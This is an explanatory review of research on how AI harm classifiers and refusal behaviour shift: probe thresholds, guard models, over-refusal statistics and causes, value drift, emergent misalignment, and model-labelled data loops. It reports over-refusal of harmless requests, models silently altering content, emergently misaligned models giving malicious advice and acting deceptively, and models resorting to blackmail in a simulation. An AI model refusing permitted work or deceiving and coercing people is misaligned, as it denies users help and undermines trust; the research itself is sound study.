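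For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and 1% of them exceed the threshold, which is therefore 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, and about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. More prompts now count as harmful, although their ranking has not changed. Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the scores accounted for most of the changes in false alarms.

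Most of the large increases came from turning a base model into a chat model, which is a bigger change than a company would usually make to a product already in use. Four of the updates replaced one released chat model with the next:

| Update to a chat model | False alarms, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% |
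| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.25 | 77%, 84% |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 1.03 | 74%, 70% |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 | 73%, 74% |

The Mistral update narrowed the category so much that the probe detected only half as many harmful prompts as before. The Llama update widened it, although the model's default instructions changed at the same time and may have contributed.

An operator can restore the false alarm rate, without new labels, by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting a new threshold. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average rate to within about 2% of its target. The repair does not necessarily restore detection. After the change from Mistral's base model to its chat version, the repaired probe caught 35% of harmful prompts on one dataset, down from 40% before the update.

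This type of failure could affect real products. Shire and Kim cite a study whose findings informed Google's use of probes to detect misuse of its Gemini chatbot. But they assume, rather than document, that a company would leave a probe and its threshold unchanged through an update.

### Boundaries that companies move on purpose

In January 2025 Meta deliberately narrowed the category of hate speech on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It renamed the policy "Hateful Conduct" and removed several prohibitions. For example, the new rules allow users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and no longer specifically forbid calling women household objects. This is the opposite of horizontal expansion, because Meta removed whole kinds of insult from the category.

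Meta changed its enforcement at the same time. It announced that it would raise the confidence threshold its automated systems must meet before removing a post. It also said it would usually act on less serious violations only after a user reported them, so its systems would judge a different mix of posts. A fall in removals after January 2025 could therefore come from the new rules, the higher threshold or the reliance on reports. Hartmann and colleagues describe a wider trend since 2024 in which platforms have loosened their rules, cut their moderation staff and restricted researchers' access to data. With less data, outsiders will find it harder to separate these causes.

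As with other concept shifts, a classifier trained on labels from the old policy would keep flagging the newly permitted insults until Meta retrained or overrode it. This is separate from whether Meta was right to change the policy, or had the right to change it alone.

With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a form of training that assesses the safety of the model's answer. Earlier refusal training had taught its models to assess the request and then either comply or refuse. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question could come from a worried parent or from someone who wants to make a toxic gas, so after refusal training a model has to answer fully or refuse based on a guess about the user's intent. Safe-completion training allows it to name the dangerous combinations and leave out details that would help someone produce the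 gas.

This makes refusal counts less informative about a model's category of harm. A newer model might classify the same material as harmful as an older one did, but leave it out of an answer instead of refusing. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes offered a summary or a version without the graphic parts, and sometimes began repeating a page but stopped partway through. They counted such partial answers as refusals only if the answers also contained one of the explicit phrases on their list. GPT-5's low refusal rate may therefore understate how much it withheld.

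Dai and colleagues call these strategies deceptive. That seems fair when a model changes the content without saying so. For example, when asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China. The criticism is less convincing when a model says it has left something out, because the user then knows to look elsewhere.

### Classifiers that read the policy

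An ordinary classifier learns a policy from examples that raters have labelled, so a new policy requires new labels. Guard models such as Llama Guard instead receive a written list of forbidden categories with each message they classify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 with weights that anyone can download, takes a longer policy from the operator and generates reasoning about how it applies before giving a verdict.

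If the forum from the earlier example used such a model and added the sentence "Insults about a person's age count as abuse" to its policy, the model could begin to flag "Okay, grandpa" immediately, without retraining. The forum would have a dated record of the change, and it could run the old and new policies on the same messages to see which verdicts differed. It could also keep its own copy of the model, which no provider could retrain without the forum's knowledge. OpenAI's moderation endpoint offers less control. Hartmann and colleagues note that it has thirteen fixed categories and that its usual name, "omni-moderation-latest", can refer to a new model at any time.

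A written policy still needs interpretation. The new sentence does not settle whether "Okay, grandpa" is an insult or a joke between friends, and the model's input may not show who is talking to whom. The forum could add that friendly teasing is allowed, but then the model would have to classify teasing as friendly or unfriendly. People have the same difficulty, as raters showed when they disagreed about Twitter's written definition of hateful conduct.

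Labelled examples can convey some of what a written rule leaves out. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform the model. The labels show where people drew the line in particular cases, including some that nobody foresaw when writing the policy. A forum could combine rules and examples by adding decided cases to its policy, although the model would still have to match each new message to the most similar case.

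Two models can apply the same policy differently, so replacing the guard model can move a category's boundary even if the policy stays the same. Sometimes a provider changes both at once. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparison because Meta had changed its list of hazards as well as the model. Operators may not keep careful records of these changes. Hartmann and colleagues warn that guard models leave the definition of harm to whoever writes the prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

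Even when the model stays the same, editing the policy can affect cases the edit was not meant to cover. Chance and Chang's exemption for reclaimed slurs, for example, also made ShieldGemma more lenient towards insults. An operator who tested the new policy only on reclaimed slurs would have missed this side effect.

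## How refusal training spreads beyond its target

A chatbot trained to refuse one kind of request often begins to over-refuse, turning down harmless requests that resemble it. Researchers have measured how far refusals spread and found training data that limits the spread, but they explain why it happens in different ways.

### What the training rewards

Refusal training typically uses two sets of examples. One pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the other pairs harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

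loss = α × (sum of l over harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (sum of l over harmless requests),

where l is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. The loss is small when the model already tends to reply as the examples do. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. If α is 1, the harmless examples drop out, and a model can do perfectly well by refusing everything.

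*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. So few refusals can have this effect because the model generalises from the requests in its training data to similar ones, some of which are harmless.

### How harmless wording becomes a cue

Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. The deception is harmful, but asking for help and creating a video are not. The training example pairs the whole request with a refusal and does not show which part justified the refusal.

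In a toy model, a chatbot's log-odds of refusing are a constant plus a weight for each phrase it detects. The constant is −3, which means about a 5% chance of refusing, and all the weights start at zero. The chatbot then trains on a request to "explain the steps" to "break into" a "filing cabinet" and "steal documents", paired with a refusal. Each training step raises the weights of all four phrases equally, because they were all present when refusing was correct.

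General harmless examples, such as a request to name the primary colours, keep the constant low but contain none of these phrases, so the weights stay high. A matched example, such as a request to explain the steps to open a filing cabinet with its key, lowers the weights of the two harmless phrases. The harmful phrases then gain weight because they alone have to produce the refusal. The results might look like this:

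| | With general harmless examples | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "explain the steps" | 2 | 0 |
| Weight of "filing cabinet" | 2 | 0 |
| Weight of "break into" | 2 | 3 |
| Weight of "steal" | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of refusing the theft request | 99% | 95% |
| Chance of refusing the request about the key | 73% | 5% |

Language models combine words in much more complicated ways, but experiments on them show a similar pattern, including the small loss of correct refusals.

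### Refusals of harmless rewrites

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal triggers" for the harmless cues left in a request once its harmful part is removed. They extracted these triggers by asking GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request without the harmful content. They then checked that GPT-4o would answer the rewritten request, and tried again if it refused.

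One training request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal sensitive documents. Its trigger asked how to get into a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then wrote three versions of the trigger, each further from the original. The first only reworded the request, the second left out "legally", and the third asked only how to get documents safely from an office.

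The researchers put such requests to an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which had rarely refused anything, before and after refusal training:

| Request | Refused before training | Refused after training on refusals only (α = 1) | Refused after training with harmless examples (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| First remove | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Second remove | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
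| Third remove | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The refusal rates of 100% and 96% are weak evidence of what triggers a refusal, because the model had seen only refusals and may have learned to refuse nearly everything. The results with harmless examples are better evidence, because refusals fell from 71% to 45% as the requests became less like the harmful ones. Rewording alone made almost no difference, which suggests that the model was not just reacting to exact phrases, although the first rewrite kept many of the same nouns.

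Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the hidden states of a version of Llama 2 trained only on refusals. The hidden states of harmless questions that the model refused were closer to those of the triggers than the hidden states of questions it answered were.

### A few matched examples against thousands of general ones

If harmless cues cause over-refusal, training on harmless examples that contain those cues should reduce it. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on refusals with either about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, or 248 examples built from the cues.

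| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless but harmful-looking prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples led to much better results on harmless requests, but also to more answers to harmful ones. The paper's text describes the resulting refusal rates as below the original level, but its figures show them above that level on all these tests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the rates are approximate.

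Another comparison supports the idea that similarity to the harmful requests matters. The model refused 55% of general questions when the harmless examples were two steps removed from the triggers, and 60% when they were three steps removed. Both rates were close to the rate with the 22,000 general examples.

The result for maths problems is harder to explain. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are routine in database work but look dangerous elsewhere. A school problem about sharing apples contains no such words. Alpaca's instructions probably differ in style from the harmful requests, so the model may have learned to answer requests written like Alpaca's and refuse the rest, including maths problems. Matched examples would prevent this because they are written like the harmful requests.

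The size of the effect also depends on how the model is trained. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of having the model imitate examples, the model refused none of the maths problems, even with general examples. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and its probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form reached only about 10%.

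### Refusing political manipulation

A company may want a chatbot to refuse only some requests on a topic. A civics tutor, for example, should explain how elections work but not write propaganda aimed at particular voters. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this kind of boundary.

They generated about 40,000 requests for political manipulation and instructed the model to refuse them, so that it would learn from refusals in its own words. A guard model checked each refusal. About 20% of the requests produced no acceptable refusal on the first attempt, and dropping them would have removed what may be the hardest cases. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this share to 0.2%. Training on the fuller set of refusals, with no harmless examples, had these effects:

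| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for political manipulation refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2% | 74% |

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts written to look dangerous. The model refused about 5 of them before the training and 185 after it. It refused them nearly as often as the political requests the training targeted.

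The drop in unsafe answers comes from the same kind of spread. The model had trained only on political requests, but its refusals expanded horizontally, to other kinds of harm. Most companies would welcome this, but the model also refused more safe prompts, so the drop in unsafe answers doesn't show that it had become better at recognising harm.

Refusal training does not have to spread this far. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with ThinkSafe, a similar method that trained the same base model on many kinds of harmful requests. ThinkSafe reported that its model refused only 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and gave unsafe answers an average of about 5.6% of the time on the three general tests.

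### What boundary pairs can repair

A boundary pair is two nearly identical requests, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. López-Ávila and colleagues made these pairs by rewriting each harmful political request twice, once as a harmful paraphrase and once as a harmless request on the same subject. They added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data. On these requests, training penalised the model if its output probabilities moved away from what they were before refusal training.

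They tested the result on 1,539 other pairs:

| | Without the harmless halves | With the harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 32.9% (507) | 4.2% (64) |
| Harmful requests correctly refused | 91.9% (1,414) | 87.7% (1,350) |

The model therefore answered 443 more harmless requests and 64 more harmful ones, a ratio of about seven to one. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to help with manipulation than to refuse a fair question. It also depends on the mix of requests the system receives. The test contains equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, but a school's civics tutor presumably gets far more harmless questions than requests for propaganda, so the change would be more attractive there.

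These results do not show that boundary pairs would have fixed the model that refused 74% of XSTest. The researchers added the pairs in a separate experiment, which used only refusals that succeeded on the first attempt. The test pairs also came from the same generator as the training pairs, although from an earlier set of prompts, so the model may have partly learned the generator's patterns.

Other kinds of harmless data did reduce refusals on XSTest. López-Ávila and colleagues first added harmless requests with answers from another model. When they replaced those answers with checked answers from Qwen itself, refusals of safe prompts fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, and unsafe answers rose modestly. Adding about 12,000 harmless requests with dangerous-looking wording also reduced refusals. For this last addition, the paper's text reports fewer unsafe answers than with refusals alone, but a figure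 caption reports more.

### Words, representations and gradients

The trigger account attributes over-refusal to cues that harmless and harmful requests share. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process is about stopping a computer program, but "how to kill" also appears in threats. Other researchers look for the cause in how the model represents requests or in how training changes the model.

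Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, which processes text in a series of layers. At layer 13, harmful requests formed a group distinguishable from harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The two groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers, which may make it harder for the model to respond to them differently. This evidence comes from plots that compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so groups that overlap in a plot may still be separate in the model.

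The optimisation account concerns the gradient, which describes how a training example would change each of the model's parameters. For a harmless request x, define the model's preference for refusing as

m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(answer | x).

When the model takes a small training step on harmful requests, this preference changes by approximately

η × (g_refuse − g_answer) · g_harmful,

where η is the size of the step and g_harmful is the average gradient from the harmful requests. The other two are the gradients that x would produce if it were paired with a refusal or with an answer. If g_harmful is more closely aligned with g_refuse than with g_answer, the model becomes more likely to refuse x, even though no example taught it to.

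Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2. The gradients from harmful requests also pointed in similar directions, so their effects accumulated, while those from harmless requests varied more. This may be why some over-refusal persists even when the training data include harmless requests that are answered correctly.

Lu and colleagues measured a related similarity, between toxic prompts and safe XSTest prompts, and it stayed high throughout training. Refusal rates for toxic and toxic-looking prompts also rose together. Two of their three models came to refuse more than 90% of toxic prompts, but they also came to refuse more than 20% of toxic-looking ones.

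These explanations are compatible. Requests with similar words and meanings tend to have similar hidden states, which tend to produce similar gradients. The formula describes how refusal spreads from one request to another, but it doesn't explain why their gradients align. They may align because the requests share cues.

The explanations suggest different remedies. Matched examples change the cues, whereas Lu and colleagues trained models to separate toxic from toxic-looking prompts internally before teaching them to refuse. They report that this reduced over-refusal while preserving safety. They used XSTest's 250 safe prompts in the first stage of training and also listed XSTest among their five tests, so the other four provide better evidence.

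Chen and colleagues pushed the hidden states of harmful and harmless examples apart. They also removed the part of the harmless examples' gradients that lay along the main directions of the harmful examples' gradients. They report up to 14% less over-refusal, in relative terms, than the next best method. Since the method changes both the representations and the gradients, we can't tell from its overall success which change matters more.

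### A wider concept or a wider habit

Zhao and colleagues found models refusing requests that the models themselves represented as harmless, so over-refusal doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot's category of harm has widened. Chen and colleagues' plots of hidden states are consistent with this, since the groups were easier to distinguish in the middle of the model than near its output.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, looked at the probabilities a model gives to possible first words of its reply. Asked how to kill someone in a video game, Qwen3-8B gave a probability of 60.8% to "I", which began its refusal, and 0.41% to "Sure", which was among the five most likely words. The researchers conclude that the model can recognise an alternative to refusing but fails to choose it. This is weak evidence, because a language model gives some probability to almost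 every word and 0.41% is very little.

Their experiment with a new way of choosing words is more convincing. The method needs no retraining and runs the model twice, once normally and once with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!". If the request is harmful, the instruction should make little difference because the model would refuse anyway. If the two runs disagree, or the model is much less confident without the instruction, the method makes refusal words less likely.

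| Model | OR-Bench prompts wrongly refused, before and after | Harmful prompts refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.2%, 30.9% | 99.3%, 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.7%, 62.6% | 99.7%, 99.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.6%, 16.7% | 99.4%, 99.7% |

The method removed about half of the wrong refusals in Llama and Qwen with almost no loss of correct ones. The models' original word probabilities must therefore have contained information that separated many harmless requests from harmful ones. This suggests that the models had a wider habit of refusing, rather than that they classified these requests as harmful. Most of Gemma's wrong refusals remained, and in those cases the model may have classified the requests as harmful.

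The distinction matters when a company uses the same model for other tasks. If only the habit of refusing has widened, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a violent video game might still correctly label a post about the game as harmless. If the concept of harm has widened, it would probably flag the post too. The refusals López-Ávila and colleagues counted can't show which happened to their model. Asking it to label the XSTest prompts as harmful or harmless would be a simple first test. Recording its hidden states, as Zhao and colleagues did with other models, would be a better one.

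### What XSTest and OR-Bench miss

XSTest (2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, plus unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench (2024) contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts that seem harmful but are not, sorted into ten categories. It also has a harder subset that strong models still tend to refuse, and a set of toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

The two tests can produce very different refusal rates for the same model. Qi and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B refused 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts and 30.6% of OR-Bench's, while Llama 3 8B refused 5.2% of XSTest's and 67.2% of OR-Bench's. Rates on the same test also vary between studies. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused only 11.1% of OR-Bench's safe prompts. Qi and colleagues' rate was probably higher because they used the test's harder subset.

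Leading models now refuse few of the prompts in these older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten collections and described the classic over-refusal tests as nearly saturated. Models may have become better at recognising harmless requests, or developers may have trained them on similar prompts.

Neither test was designed for specialist work, where over-refusal is still common. When *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, they refused 20.0% of the benign ones, or 38.0% if partial answers count as refusals. Across benign and riskier prompts together, refusal rates ranged from under 1% for some models to about 95% for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts but 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk.

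An average can also hide over-refusal that affects particular groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama 3 8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Perspective made a similar mistake when it gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

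### Over-refusal in current models

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models, most of them small or a few years old. Their wrong refusals on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
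| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.40, but the table does show that a model can do well on both or badly on both. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of toxic and toxic-looking prompts rise together. The two findings are compatible because Lu and colleagues followed individual models through training, while Al Hasan and Biswas compared models whose developers had used different data and methods.

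Over-refusal is much rarer in Anthropic's latest figures. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results on harmless requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. It also gives the share of responses to harmful requests that did not assist the harm. Anthropic tested each model through its programming interface (API) without extra instructions, and on claude.ai with the site's standard instructions.

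| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

The instructions on claude.ai made all four models safer but also made them refuse harmless requests slightly more often, by at most about one request in 100.

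Newer models have shifted in different directions. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, showed the opposite pattern when tested as a software agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested but refused malicious requests least often.

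These figures also leave out some refusals that users may see, because Anthropic tested the models without the separate classifiers that screen requests in its products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5 with safeguards active. In one general index, an older Claude model answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, in place of Fable 5. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic has since adjusted the classifiers for Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests, but it expects them to keep blocking some as a precaution.

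## Further training, and models that learn from their own labels

Developers use refusal training to change how a model handles harmful requests. Training for other purposes, such as following instructions or writing code, can also change the opinions a model expresses and how it behaves. If that model then labels data for its successor, small errors in its labels can build up.

### Opinions picked up from ordinary training data

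In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through the two usual stages of post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers, and the second, preference optimisation, trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. At intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

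Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When Llama 3 3B was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead hardly increased the probability of a neutral answer, but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These changes match the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

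Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on standard datasets changes stances very little, although one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, which is not small compared with 0.38. They attribute the mostly small effects to the datasets, in which the better and worse answers differ mainly in style. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive one as better, a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support on immigration by 0.53.

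All of this is evidence that models' behaviour changed, but it does not show that their categories did. A model could become neutral about immigration policy and still label the same insults to immigrants as abusive.

### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the original 2025 experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on other subjects. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code requested for teaching.

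The teaching-material result suggests that the models learned from more than the code itself. One explanation is that a model infers from its training data what kind of author would write it, and then writes like that author everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identifies a few directions in the model's hidden states that seem to represent such an author and were present before the narrow training. Removing them throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the narrow training raised it to as much as 45.4%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a model's hidden states before narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

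The effect may be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. The apparent ability of a few good examples to cure misaligned models almost immediately depended largely on the length of the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested.

A model that gives harmful advice might have stopped classifying it as harmful, or it might classify it as before and give it anyway. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, provide some evidence for the second possibility. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models'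 answers for harm and asked the models to rate themselves, with both scores running from 0 to 1:

| Training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models averaged 0.07 across the study's measures. If the misaligned models' category of harm had narrowed to exclude their own conduct, they should have rated themselves harmless. But the researchers acknowledge that a model may learn to describe itself as a villain without judging its conduct. The second row suggests this, because self-ratings fell almost to normal while the answers remained fairly harmful.

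The models trained on wrong trivia answers also changed their responses to a questionnaire about moral values, especially on caring for others. The questionnaire measures which values a model endorses, not which cases it classifies as harm. A more direct test would have the models sort the same messages into harmful and harmless before and after the narrow training.

A model's conduct can also diverge from its judgment without narrow training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated company in which models that score well on ordinary tests of safety and judgment sometimes resorted to blackmail. Labelling is also a kind of conduct, so a model that can still tell harmful messages from harmless ones might label them wrongly. A successor trained on those labels would then learn a different boundary between harmful and harmless messages.

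### Models that label data for other models

Language models now do much of the work human raters used to do. Kath and colleagues describe them labelling training data, detecting abuse, helping with appeals and auditing the results. When a model labels the data for its successor, the process becomes a loop in which the model labels messages, developers filter out doubtful labels and train a new model on the rest, and the new model labels the next batch.

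The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes much of such a loop. The training data contained more than 1.19 million examples. To label the unlabelled ones, the team combined the votes of several Qwen models, with a small human-labelled set as a reference. The team then split the data in half, trained models on each half and used them to relabel the opposite half. They corrected further errors by relabelling again with a Qwen model as the teacher. The finished guard model also supplied feedback for training a chat model. The loop would be complete if that chat model labelled data for the next guard model.

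Models can produce good labels. The Qwen models' votes had an F1 score above 0.9 against human labels. Kath and colleagues also cite a study of media bias in which classifiers trained on the majority vote of three language models outperformed the models that had voted. Voting removes errors that the models make separately, but not errors they share.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a shared error of this kind. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% of 1.25 million news comments toxic, compared with 7.6% by majority vote of the crowd raters. It was especially likely to flag comments that addressed someone directly. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups, respectively.

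A higher threshold would not solve this problem. Yue and Vance tested seven language models on a smaller sample and made each flag only as many comments as the raters did. Every model was still at least three times as likely to flag a harmless comment with four or more second-person words as one with none. A classifier trained on these labels would probably learn to treat direct address as a sign of abuse, much as Perspective once did with the word "gay".

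The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Kath and colleagues cite research in which chat models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much text as abusive, while models trained only to follow instructions, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little.

### Where the boundary comes to rest

A toy example shows how a small bias builds up. Suppose messages lie on a scale of severity from 0 to 1, and human raters count everything above 0.60 as abusive. Let b be how far the model's boundary has fallen below 0.60, so a positive b means the category has widened.

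In each round, a share r of the training labels comes fresh from humans, whose offset is zero. The rest come from the current model, whose offset is b. Labelling, filtering and training together add a bias d. The next model's offset is therefore

new b = (1 − r) × b + d.

The boundary comes to rest when the new offset equals the old one. Then b = (1 − r) × b + d, so r × b = d and

b = d / r.

If d is 0.01 and humans supply 5% of the labels, the offset settles at 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, which lowers the boundary from 0.60 to 0.40. If "Okay, grandpa" has a severity of 0.46, it then counts as abuse, even though no single round moved the boundary by more than 0.01.

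Starting from zero, the offset after t rounds is (d / r) × [1 − (1 − r)^t]. With d = 0.01, this gives:

| Rounds | No human labels | 5% human labels | 20% human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Resting point | None | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Without human labels, the offset grows by 0.01 every round until the boundary reaches the end of the scale. Even a small share of human labels stops this growth, because they pull the model's boundary back more strongly the further it moves from the human one. If d is −0.01, the category narrows instead, and with 5% human labels the boundary settles at 0.80.

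Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a similar result for a dataset that gains m human labels and k model labels each round. If training adds at most δ to whatever bias the data already contain, the total bias never exceeds

[(m + k) / m] × δ.

The human share r is m / (m + k), so this limit equals δ / r. This is an upper bound, and the actual bias may be much smaller, partly because δ tends to shrink as the dataset grows.

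Their experiments used small models but show how much δ matters. In one, half the pictures showed dogs, and the model supplied the labels for 80% of the new pictures. The share it classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. In another, about 70% of the people in a set of photographs were labelled female. The first model already labelled 90% of them female, and that share rose to 97% after 16 rounds.

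One source of bias is giving every message its most likely label. If three in ten raters consider "Okay, grandpa" abusive, a model that does this labels every copy harmless. If six in ten do, it labels every copy abusive. Either way, the raters' disagreement is missing from the labels used to train its successor. Taori and Hashimoto found that models which reproduce the mix of labels in their training data are more stable. In the first case, such a model would label about three copies in ten abusive, which preserves the disagreement.

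### Tests of repeated training

The toy model assumes that the bias is the same in every round, but it may change. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models tend to favour their own outputs and that this preference grows when they reward themselves. The toy model also puts all messages on one scale, but the bias that Yue and Vance found would bring heated replies into the category while leaving third-person insults mostly where they were. If developers discard labels that the model is unsure about, they remove many borderline messages, so the remaining human labels may do little to keep the boundary from moving.

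In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output without fresh human data. Each round started from a fresh copy of the original model. The traits usually persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew markedly in only 12 of 270 runs. When they wrote chat answers, superstitious optimism grew in some runs with 24 starting examples, but with 26 it had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

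In terms of the toy model, d was usually close to zero or negative. The exception was DPO when the same model kept training from round to round, where traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. This setup builds in a bias because the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so every round rewarded a further move in the same direction. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented the growth.

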